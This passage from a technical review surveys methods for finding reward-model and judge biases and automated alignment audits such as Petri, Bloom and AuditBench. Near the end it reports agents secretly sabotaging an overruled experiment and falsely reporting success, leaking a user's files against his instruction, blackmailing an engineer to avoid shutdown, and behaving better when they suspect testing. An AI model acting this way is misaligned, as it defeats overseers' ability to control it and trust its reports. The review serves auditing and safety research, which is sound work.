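Length may account for some of the gains. The rewriters had instructions to keep the approximate length, but several sampled answers were one-line refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health to such an answer makes it several times longer. GPT-5 mini gave at least 95% of each rewriter's output 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing little besides the target attribute. But GPT-5 mini was also one of the rewriters, and its grading instructions allowed any change needed to add the attribute.

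Each confirmed bias comes with hundreds of pairs of answers that differ mainly in one named attribute. Two related methods, BiasScope and RewardExplainer, then train on what they find.

### Triple spaces between words

The spacing bias is the clearest example of a bias that no designer named. Wang and colleagues trace it to a typo in one sampled answer. A language model proposed a bias based on that typo, and the search revised the description in four steps to "triple spaces between words".

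In the final test on political questions, the three rewriters' versions gained 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 in reward. A gap of that size means about a 76% chance of winning. The judge chose the triple-spaced version 2% of the time, so it is hard to dispute that this is a flaw.

A check of the original answers found none with triple spacing throughout, so WIMHF could not have learned this attribute from them. The search reached it by starting from something in the data and testing exaggerated or altered versions. Five of the 17 candidates had a measured frequency of zero in the original answers.

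A person could have thought of odd spacing. Wu and colleagues drew up their 28 alterations by hand, and they acknowledge that there are always more kinds to try.

Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The reward rose clearly on eleven, by up to 2.37 for conspiracy theories, and fell clearly on seven, by up to 3.68 for workplace emails. The unweighted average change over the 20 topics was +0.07. The bias was visible because the search treated each topic separately. Anyone who had listed spacing in advance and tested it on a broad mix of prompts might have concluded that it didn't affect the reward.

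The reward for triple spaces may not matter in practice, because a chat model almost never writes them and so may never receive it during training. Wang and colleagues concede that policies may not learn some of the biases they found for this reason, but argue that it is hard to predict which ones will come up.

### What the search can miss

To estimate how many biases the search overlooks, Wang and colleagues planted some. They chose three attributes that a simple program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headings, and lists. They used one model as both the reward model and the judge, adding a bonus to the reward model's score for every answer with the attribute and subtracting the same amount from the judge's score. They added random noise to both scores to stand in for everything else that affects a reward, then checked whether the language model proposed the planted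 attribute.

It often did so even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. How common the attribute was mattered more. Detection worked best when many answers had the attribute and many lacked it, and got worse when the attribute was rare or nearly universal. Each estimate rests on only ten trials, so ten successes out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 72%, and five out of ten with anything from 24% to 76%.

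From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that the search probably "hasn't missed any obvious and pervasive biases". That seems fair if "obvious" means obvious to a language model. Openers, headings and lists are among the best-known biases of reward models, and a language model could suggest them without looking at the scores. Wang and colleagues suspect something similar because the proposals survived so much noise. A better test would plant a bias that nobody has written about. The experiment also covers only the first step. It doesn't show how often later rounds recover a rare attribute, as they did with triple spaces, or lose a real one.

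OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example of a rare but consequential bias. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors with creatures in them, and the models began using these metaphors outside that personality too. After users and employees noticed the pattern, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward favoured the answers with them in 76.2% of datasets.

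A search like Wang and colleagues' might well have missed the goblins. The nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of those mentioning goblins, so a set of topics without that personality would have contained few examples. The judge also might not have penalized the examples it was shown. OpenAI describes a single "little goblin" as harmless or even charming, and the problem was only how often they appeared, which a judge can't detect by comparing two answers at a time.

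### What people still supplied

People wrote the 20 topics, which limit what the search can find. Fein and colleagues tested 8B models from the same Skywork series and found a position bias, but this search could not have found it because none of the 20 topics involves choosing from a list of options. Wang and colleagues also warn that prompts written for such topics may not resemble what real users ask, and they take the 13 topics without a result as a sign that more biases remain.

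A less visible limit is that the instructions to the rewriters favour attributes that a local edit can add. Rewriters are told to add the attribute with a minimal change and, by default, to keep the answer's length, style and tone. This works well for testing a stock phrase or an extra sentence. A bias towards a certain style, such as the preference for particular models' writing that Fein and colleagues report, is harder to test because the rewriter would have to change the style it is supposed to preserve. An attribute like sound reasoning is also hard to add with a small edit, because it depends on the whole answer.

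Claude's judgements determine which of the remaining preferences count as flaws. Sometimes the judgement is uncontroversial, as with the invented quotations. But someone might reasonably want a chatbot to mention mental health support to a frightened user who believes in a conspiracy, and the judge still preferred the response that did so in about a fifth of pairs. If Claude judged against something valuable that the reward model rightly favoured, the search would wrongly report it as a bias. People could catch this error in a final manual check of the candidates.

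### When the judge has the same bias

The opposite error is harder to catch because the search, like Adv-RM, finds only errors on which its two models disagree. If the reward model and the judge both overrate flattery, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search rejects flattery as a candidate. The selection step makes such a bias even harder to find, because it first discards the candidates that the judge rates highly.

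Skywork's training makes such overlap plausible. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the series learned from 26 million preference pairs. About a million came from a first stage in which people verified a small set of labels and language models used those as examples for labelling more. The rest were public pairs without human labels, and only language models and reward models checked them. If the language models favoured flattering responses, the reward model could have learned the same bias, and Claude might share it.

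Nobody seems to have measured how far Skywork's errors coincide with Claude's, but there is evidence on judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a reward model benchmark. Each chose the right answer 91% to 93% of the time, but the three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

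n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Adding two more frontier models as judges would thus add less than the equivalent of half an independent judge. The correlation between frontier models and small open ones was only 0.07. That is mildly reassuring here, since Skywork-V2-8B is a small open model, though it was trained on stronger models' labels. It also suggests adding a few weaker judges to the panel, since they would make more mistakes but not the same ones as the frontier models.

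Other comparisons also find that models share tendencies, and averaging several judges does not remove a tendency they all have. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models with the same developer or base architecture. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports shared errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of how verbose an answer was correlated at 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

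The manual check can't make up for this, because people can reject false biases among the surviving candidates but never see the real ones that the judge filtered out. To find biases that both models share, they would have to review the attributes that the reward model favours most, regardless of how the judge rates them.

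## Turning discovered biases into new training pairs: BiasScope and RewardExplainer

Wang and colleagues, whose search turned up triple spaces, produced a list of confirmed biases but did not retrain the reward model on them. BiasScope and RewardExplainer add a retraining step. In both, a language model examines a trained model's behaviour and names an attribute, a program builds preference pairs around that attribute, and training on the pairs is meant to remove the bias.

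### How BiasScope builds its library

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) looks for biases in judge models rather than reward models. The judge is an ordinary chat model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. BiasScope starts with a library of seven known biases: length, position, authority (trusting whatever cites experts), sentiment, compassion fade (judging a text differently when it carries the name of a famous model), refinement awareness (judging a text differently when told it is a revised draft) and fallacy oversight (ignoring bad reasoning behind a correct conclusion).

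Each round has five steps.

1. A larger model, the teacher, takes the worse answer in each RewardBench pair and rewrites it to show a bias drawn at random from the library. The answer's final conclusion has to stay the same.
2. The judge compares the answers and gives its reasons. Where it chose wrongly, it has to explain the choice again in more depth.
3. The teacher reads the pair and the explanation, decides whether a "cognitive bias" caused the mistake, and if so writes a name and a definition.
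4. The teacher drops any candidate that closely resembles an entry already in the library.
5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs with objectively correct labels, to show the new bias. If the judge's error rate goes up, the bias joins the library.

The loop stops when a round adds nothing, or after four rounds.

BiasScope, with Qwen 2.5 72B as the teacher, validated between 14 and 48 biases for each of seven small open judges. Rewriting the wrong answers to show these biases raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points on average. The weakest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the most biases, and a newer one with 8 billion had the fewest.

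### What a validated bias is

The rule in the fifth step makes no allowance for chance. A candidate with no effect passes about half the time, since the error rate is as likely to rise as to fall. "Moral licensing" entered the library of the 8-billion-parameter judge because errors rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. The same judge's error rate on the unaltered pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round.

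The 6.9-point increase is also somewhat inflated, because Lai and colleagues measured the surviving biases on the same pairs they had used to select them. For a judge that guessed at random, this selection alone would produce an average rise of about 2.3 points, so most of the increase is probably real.

The cause is harder to identify. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote each test answer twice so that the side effects of rewriting would cancel. BiasScope instead compares a rewritten answer with an original one, so if a judge prefers the teacher's prose in general, every candidate bias is more likely to pass. The weakest judge's library contains both a "complexity bias" and a "simplification bias". A judge could favour complexity on some questions and simplicity on others, but a general preference for the teacher's prose would also let both pass.

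Length is another possible cause. On RewardBench, rewrites showing a mixture of biases were about 30% longer than the originals and raised two judges' error rates by about 21 points. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewrites to roughly the original length, the rise shrank to 2.2 points. They conclude from the remaining effect that length is not the main cause, but about nine tenths of the effect disappeared. Cutting an answer can also remove the biased passage, so the test doesn't settle how much of the effect was due to length.

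Many of the named biases also overlap. The 14 biases of the 8-billion-parameter judge include length, which was one of the seeds. Seven others are defined as a preference for more detail or explanation, including "educational value bias" and "educational bias", which the merging step failed to combine. The five biases with the largest effects are all in this group.

Other names describe mistakes rather than biases. In the case labelled "algorithm misidentification bias", the judge mistook one primality test for another. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls such failures judgement errors, because the judge misjudges an answer's quality instead of reacting to something irrelevant. It classes fallacy oversight, one of BiasScope's seeds, the same way. The distinction matters for training because a neutral pair can teach a model to ignore length, but a model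 that can't recognise an algorithm needs to learn about algorithms.

### When the library stops growing

The number of biases levelled off within four rounds for most judges. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that the search gradually exhausts the biases it can discover. Many biases that the search can't discover could still remain.

In their own experiments, the number of biases found depended on the search. A single round found 12 biases in Mistral 7B using a quarter of RM-Bench, another benchmark, and 27 using all of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the full procedure found 29 biases with Qwen 2.5 72B as the teacher, but 19 and 9 with two other teachers. As the library of biases grows, it also becomes harder for a candidate to count as new, especially once the library has broad entries such as "content bias" and "relevance bias".

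The naming prompt narrows the search further because it is limited to cognitive biases, and a preference for triple spaces hardly counts as one. When Lai and colleagues replaced the seven seeds with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes, the search found almost no social biases beyond the seeds. They suggest that social biases largely don't affect judges, but the prompt's wording could also explain the result. Length bias, by contrast, reappeared for all three judges tested, with a definition that matches the example in the prompt word for word.

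*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a stricter method but has the same limit. A language model writes each suspected shortcut as a small program that returns true or false for any text. UNMASK keeps a shortcut only if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in held-out data, after correcting for the number of candidates. On a standard reasoning task, edits that removed the shortcuts showed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten remaining shortcuts and RoBERTa on six. The first two stages also work on reward model data. If UNMASK finds nothing, there may still be a shortcut that is hard to express as a short program.

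Running two searches with different teachers, seeds and data, then counting the overlap, could give a better estimate of coverage. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. If one search finds 20 biases, the other finds 25, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 25 / 10 = 50. Together the searches have found 35, so about 15 remain. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that all biases are equally easy to find. Searches by language models would tend to miss the same biases, so the true total would probably be higher.

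### Training on the discovered biases

To correct the judges, Lai and colleagues took a cleaned version of UltraFeedback and had the teacher rewrite the rejected answers to show biases from the library. They then trained two judges by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward with

β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

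where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred answer and less likely to write the rejected one.

Judges trained on the altered data made fewer errors on RewardBench than those trained on the original data, with error rates of 13.3% against 20.6% for Mistral and 20.3% against 23.2% for Llama. Most of the difference arose because the original data made the judges worse. Before this training, their error rates were 14.3% and 21.5%, so the altered data improved them by about one percentage point, mainly on reasoning questions. Both judges got worse on safety questions, where Mistral's error rate rose from 13.6% to 20.2%.

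RewardBench is also where the search found the biases, so the result doesn't show that the correction carries over to new material. Lai and colleagues also didn't train a judge on the seven seeds alone, so the biases the machine named may have contributed nothing.

There is better evidence that the biases themselves carry over from one judge to another. Lai and colleagues took ten biases found in the weakest judge and used them to write ten variants of every JudgeBench pair. They kept the variants that Qwen3 32B judged wrongly in both answer orders, checked them by hand and removed those whose two answers had become equivalent. The remaining 1,178 pairs form the benchmark JudgeBench-Pro. GPT-4o's error rate was 36.7% on JudgeBench and 74.7% on JudgeBench-Pro, and the average error rate for five large models rose by 25.9 points. Some of this increase is due to selection, because pairs that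 Qwen3 32B would have got wrong without any rewriting were more likely to be kept.

### RewardExplainer: explanations tested against the scores

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works with reward models proper. It trains a small language model, the explainer, to read two answers and describe in a few short phrases why the reward model scored one above the other. The explainer writes free text, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of attributes.

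The explainer first learns from about 4,800 pairs for which GPT-4o has written explanations. These may sound plausible without being true, so the second stage tests them. For an explanation m, a language model adds the behaviour to the lower-scored answer y_L and removes it from the higher-scored answer y_H, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passes if

r(x, y_L with m) > r(x, y_L) and r(x, y_H without m) < r(x, y_H)

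In one example, the user asks why cattle can fly. The proposed explanation for the scores is that the reward model favours a direct answer before any background. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, and removing the direct answer from the start of the better one lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The test shows which quality the reward model responds to, and that quality may be a good one.

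Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred items in new preference pairs, and an equal number of failed explanations become the rejected items. The explainer then trains on these pairs with DPO, so its training signal comes from the reward model's own scores. Across three reward models and three explainers, 38% to 48% of the explanations passed both tests after this training, compared with 25% to 40% before it and 35% to 38% for explanations straight from GPT-4o. More than half still fail at least one test, so a developer has to run the tests before using an explanation to build data.

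### Six biases from 50 pairs

To look for biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then grouped the remaining explanations and removed those that seemed to describe real quality, leaving six biases. Human labels thus replace part of Claude's role in Wang and colleagues' search, though a language model still makes the final selection.

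Fifty pairs is a small sample. An attribute that appears in one pair in a hundred has a 60% chance of being absent from all 50. If the reward model agrees with people three quarters of the time, it disagrees with them on only about a dozen pairs, and only those pairs can reveal a bias.

For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answers in 500 Skywork preference pairs to add that bias. A second GPT-4o call checked that the bias was present only in the rejected answer and that the preferred answer was still better. For RM-Mistral, 775 pairs passed both checks, about a quarter of the 3,000 that six biases would give. As in the five-bias experiment, the answers differ in quality as well as in the bias, so the pairs are not strictly targeted.

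He and colleagues repeated the procedure for two more reward models, FsfairX and a small Skywork model. They mixed the new pairs with an equal number of general ones and retrained each reward model. For comparison, they also retrained it on the same total number of general pairs alone. This comparison is fairer than BiasScope's because it separates the effect of the new pairs from the effect of more training. The table gives percentage accuracy.

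| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | General pairs only | With bias pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 74.77 | 77.84 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.59 | 65.13 | 70.41 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.57 | 59.43 | 60.29 |
| RM-Mistral | RewardHackBench | 70.22 | 76.22 | 78.70 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBiasBench | 69.04 | 70.10 | 74.54 |
| RM-Mistral | JudgeBench | 63.51 | 61.60 | 62.18 |
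| Skywork | RewardHackBench | 76.94 | 77.56 | 77.97 |
| Skywork | JudgeBiasBench | 75.77 | 76.36 | 76.64 |
| Skywork | JudgeBench | 70.69 | 71.47 | 70.29 |

RewardHackBench, from *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), pairs good answers with versions that contain one flaw a reward model might miss, such as an invented legal citation. On its 967 test pairs, training on the bias pairs instead of general data helped FsfairX judge about 30 more pairs correctly, RM-Mistral 24 more and Skywork four more. Skywork's gain is well within chance, and its gain on JudgeBiasBench is just as slight. For FsfairX and RM-Mistral, the gains on JudgeBiasBench were larger, at 5.3 and 4.4 points.

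General data alone produced 60% to 71% of each model's total improvement on RewardHackBench. Although most of the six biases concern style, the bias pairs did no better than general data for any of the three models in the benchmark's style category, where polished writing hides a fault. They helped more in its sycophancy category, which includes answers that drop proper caveats. General data had made all three models worse there, and the bias pairs reversed the decline fully for two models and partly for Skywork.

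### Are the names new?

The six biases look similar to ones already named in earlier work. The table sets each beside the closest entry in two earlier lists, the five biases in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* and the twelve in Zhou and colleagues' JudgeBiasBench. The last column gives related words from GPT-4o's prompt for writing the explainer's first training examples.

| Discovered bias | What it adds to an answer | Closest earlier name | Related words in the prompt |
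|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Restatement with no new content | Length | Unnecessary length, redundancy |
| Polished prestige style | Formal or technical wording | Jargon | Prestige language |
| Assertive decisiveness | Firmer wording than the content supports | Assertiveness | Confidence |
| Contextual mirroring | The user's own details and feelings, repeated | Sycophancy, in part | Validation, in part |
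| Scope broadening | Related uses nobody asked about | Vagueness, in part | None |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Precise ranges or confidence levels | Concreteness, in part | Confidence, in part |

The first three are known biases under slightly different names, and the designers had suggested all three in the prompt. About a fifth of the training data came from two collections built around named biases, the five-bias dataset and PreferenceHack. Chai, Mitra and colleagues (*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, 2025) made the text part of PreferenceHack by adding length, list formatting or a positive tone to wrong answers. Training on such pairs gives an explainer practice at giving these explanations.

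The apparent bias toward quantified uncertainty has the best claim to be new. Fein and colleagues found that reward models mark down answers that admit uncertainty, whereas RM-Mistral seems to reward uncertainty expressed as a number. This preference may reflect a quirk of the data, since some of the sample answers He and colleagues print end with a line such as "Confidence: 95%". The triple-space bias also began as a quirk of one answer, but it was still real.

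Finding a bias that already has a name can still be useful. A developer who knows of fifty possible biases doesn't know which ones a particular reward model has, and RewardExplainer can narrow the list by testing. Its descriptions are also more specific than "length" or "sycophancy", which makes it easier to instruct a rewriter. For the argument about unnamed attributes, though, it matters whether a method picks from a designer's suggestions or finds biases no designer had thought of, and the results so far mostly show the first.

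The benchmarks could not have revealed the second kind. Zhou and colleagues named their twelve biases in advance, and RewardHackBench's designers did the same with its thirteen patterns. RewardExplainer could have corrected a bias that nobody had heard of without changing either score.

Planted biases would be a more direct test if they were too arbitrary for a language model to guess. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports a suitable example, a reward model that scored the answer containing the word "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs with otherwise similar content. Researchers could train reward models with a dozen preferences like this, hide the list from whoever runs the search, and count how many the search finds.

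For biases that arise naturally, the baseline should be guessing. A language model that has seen no scores could list likely reward model biases, and the same add-and-remove tests could be run on each one. Only confirmed biases missing from that list would count as discoveries. He and colleagues could also retrain their explainer without the two bias collections and without the hints in the prompt, to see which of the six biases it still finds.

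Discovering new biases does not by itself show that naming them improves the training data. The missing experiment would retrain one copy of a reward model on pairs targeting its discovered biases and another on the same number of pairs targeting a standard list of biases, such as length, jargon and flattery. It would then test both copies on failures that neither set of pairs targeted, such as the answers a policy learns to write when trained against each copy.

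## Model-written evaluations

To help find failures that no training pair targeted, language models can write test questions or whole conversations for another model. These evaluations mostly test the chat models that write the answers, whereas the searches described so far test reward models and judges.

### Models write the questions, people choose the topics

Perez and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the approach in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They described a trait, such as wanting to avoid being shut down, and had a language model write statements that someone with the trait would or would not agree with. A second model estimated how well each statement fit its label, and the researchers kept the clearest ones. They then showed chat models each statement and asked whether the models would say it.

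The team used this method and more elaborate versions of it to make 154 datasets. Most covered personality, political and religious views, ethics and potentially dangerous goals. Others covered sycophancy, risks from advanced AI and gender bias. Crowdworkers rated the questions highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels.

In the sycophancy tests, each opinion question followed a short model-written biography of an imaginary user, such as a liberal or a conservative. On questions about philosophy and natural language processing research, the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, gave the answer that matched the user's views more than 90% of the time. Smaller models did so less often, and training on human feedback did not remove this tendency. More of that training also made models express stronger views on gun rights and immigration and a greater desire to avoid being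 shut down.

The researchers chose the traits themselves. They measured how strongly models showed each one and how that changed with model size and training, but they had no dataset for traits that nobody on the team had thought to describe.

### What Petri and Bloom need from people

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates more of the work. A person writes a seed instruction, usually a few sentences describing a situation. An auditor model acts it out with the model under test, playing the user and inventing files and tools as needed. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

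Some of the 111 seeds in the first release specify a behaviour, such as disabling a hospital's monitoring system, but others don't. In one of the latter, the auditor is instructed to communicate only in up and down arrows and try to get the model to misbehave. The judge's dimensions also include catch-alls such as "misaligned behavior", so a conversation can score highly for something that isn't in its seed.

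People still have to think of the situations. Anthropic found in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios but good at varying them. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and advises users to look for ideas in real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Anthropic's audits draw on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. A small pilot, *AlphaPetri*, generates seeds by evolutionary search and reports results comparable to those from human-written seeds.

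*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a named behaviour instead. A researcher describes the behaviour, and language models invent scenarios, act them out and score each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Anthropic passed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026, and Petri's third version integrates Bloom. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* comes with more than 20 ready-made behaviours and can write the seeds and scoring rubric for any other behaviour a user describes.

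Even when a person has chosen the behaviour to test, the model that writes or runs the test affects what it covers. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions. GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. In another test, the target model was instructed to become more peppy as a conversation went on. The target scored only about one point higher than an ordinary model when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six points higher when the other models did.

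Petri's more open approach lets people name a failure after seeing it. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts. In one scenario, an AI agent at a research lab has objected to an experiment and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the experiment's key input with zeros and reported that the experiment had completed successfully.

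Another scenario involves a company founder who wants to hide a $35,000 payment from investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped him do it. In another, it passed facts from his files to a lawyer and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop. These failures are nearly opposite and would need different corrections.

### Asking a model what might matter

The ICML paper *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) automates the choice of topic as well. It studies models that make yes-or-no decisions about job interviews, loans and university admissions. For each task, a language model reads 30 applications and lists attributes that might influence a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions.

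For each attribute, a language model then writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Only applications where the decision changes count as evidence. If b of them succeed only in the version with more of the attribute, and c only in the version with less, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

For example, 65 changes in one direction and 35 in the other give a test statistic of 9, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 0.3% of the time. That meets the usual 5% threshold for a single attribute, but when 50 attributes are tested, the method divides the threshold by 50, and the result falls short of the new threshold of 0.1%.

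The method is meant to find biases that someone reading the model's stated reasoning would miss, so it also drops any attribute that appears as a stated reason in more than 30% of the model's responses in the changed cases.

Across seven models, the search found the gender and race biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand on the same résumés, as well as some they had not covered. QwQ-32B offered interviews 4.0 percentage points more often when a résumé showed Spanish ability, although the job description had no language requirement. A follow-up test suggested that this was partly an ethnic or cultural preference, not just a preference for multilingual applicants. In loan decisions, three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, and two favoured formal writing.

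All of the reported effects passed the paired test, but a third have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so individual results need some caution. But the main findings seem fairly stable. In five repetitions of the loan task with one model, the search found gender bias every time and the preference for proficient English four times.

The method works much like the guessing baseline suggested above for RewardExplainer. It found biases that the earlier manual study had missed, so the baseline would be hard to beat. But a model that never sees the decisions cannot follow up an odd result, whereas Wang and colleagues' search did so when a typo led it to triple spaces. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that biases the language model doesn't think of go untested, and suggest letting human experts add others to the test.

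To test the method, they instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise each of 20 concepts without mentioning it, which gave 40 test cases. The search detected the bias in 85% of them. In all six misses, it misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as an open statement of the bias. No miss came from failing to propose the concept, but a language model might have suggested these concepts anyway, as with the biases that Wang and colleagues planted.

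### How often auditors find a planted behaviour

Other researchers have planted behaviours in chat models and measured how often an automated auditor identifies them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, tested three kinds of auditor. An evaluation agent receives a description of a behaviour and builds a test for it. A red-teaming agent receives no description and holds hundreds of conversations, which people then review. An investigator also receives no description, but it can use training data and tools that examine the model's internal activity.

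The investigator's target was a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught it about biases in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited biases that this training had never rewarded. Training on a few named biases thus affected others, though the model had already learned about those too.

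Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, using several training methods to make 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

| Auditor | Starting information | Success |
|---|---|---|
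| Anthropic's evaluation agent | Description of the behaviour | 88% of runs |
| Bloom (Gupta and colleagues) | Description of the behaviour | 9 of 10 behaviours |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent | No description | 7 of 10 behaviours |
| Anthropic's investigator, single run | No description | 13% |
| Anthropic's investigator, many runs pooled | No description | 42% |
| AuditBench investigator (Sheshadri and colleagues), chat only | No description | 35.5% |
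| AuditBench investigator, with summaries from Petri | No description | 30.9% |
| AuditBench investigator, with the best tool | No description | 58.0% |

Success in the first two rows means distinguishing models with the behaviour from models without it, while in the other rows it means finding out what the behaviour is. The planted behaviours and scoring rules also differ, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, auditors did much better when someone had already named the behaviour. Bloom's single failure was on self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one.

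Pooling runs helped Anthropic's investigator less than it might have. The 42% success rate in the table comes from combining many runs, but just four independent runs with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Either the investigator tended to make the same mistakes across runs, or the agent that combined the runs often overlooked a correct answer. Anthropic reports that the investigator tended to fixate on early hypotheses within single runs.

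In AuditBench, the Petri summaries helped the investigator recognise some behaviours but made others harder to recognise. The investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 without them. It recognised that a model was withholding information to protect animals in 37 runs with the summaries and in 60 without them. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that Petri's default seeds cover a narrow range, mostly opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. The investigator also relied on the summaries when it had them, and questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them.

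A clue from the model itself was sometimes more useful. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary conversations rarely revealed this. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated such users, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

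The investigators did not always correctly name the failures they found. One model had been planted with a tendency to become more peppy during a conversation. The Petri summaries described its rising enthusiasm directly, but the investigators interpreted it as sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

Two newer methods look for hidden behaviours without needing a description of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text. The reference model has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour from this text, so the method flags prompts on which the two models differ. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a small part of a model on a fixed set of examples can bring out a hidden behaviour even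 when nobody knows what triggers it. Like REFORM, these methods can produce examples of a failure before anyone has named it. But the reference-model method can flag only prompts that an auditor runs, so those prompts must include one that triggers the behaviour.

Tests also miss a failure if the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, which led to a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models said they were being tested. A model may still recognise a test without saying so.

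### From a failed test to training data

An evaluation by itself doesn't constrain the model. Someone has to turn the failures it finds into training data by deciding what was wrong with each answer and supplying a better one. BiasScope and RewardExplainer automate this step, but Petri and Bloom only evaluate.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to reduce misconduct seen in earlier tests, where Claude models acting as agents had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. This lowered the rate of misconduct on the original tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the model also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these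 transcripts lowered it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios like the tests did not, however, reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Another dataset, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, matched the improvement on the original tests with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and also improved the audit scores. The model never has an opportunity to blackmail anyone in this dataset, so the results show that data can correct a failure it doesn't depict. But most of these experiments trained the model directly on good answers, so they don't show that preference pairs would generalise the same way.

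In the same work, Kutasov and colleagues also used scores from Anthropic's reward model to choose the training transcripts, and the results were even worse than when a language model chose them. They think the reward model was a poor guide to good conduct in such situations. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's alignment training used ordinary chats without tools. Preference pairs from such chats can teach a reward model little about how an agent should use a company's email. Adding tools to the training environments substantially reduced misconduct, even though the user's requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help with them.

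When a developer builds pairs from a discovered failure, the description of that failure determines what the pairs correct. Suppose a developer accepts the AuditBench investigators' mistaken diagnosis and builds pairs against sycophancy. One answer in each pair agrees with the user and the other doesn't, but both are equally excited. The excitement cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so the pairs provide no direct pressure against it. Even if the developer names the failure correctly, single-turn pairs may not help, because one answer can't show excitement growing over a conversation. The prompt has to include the earlier turns so that the reward model can compare a calm continuation with one that is more excited than before.

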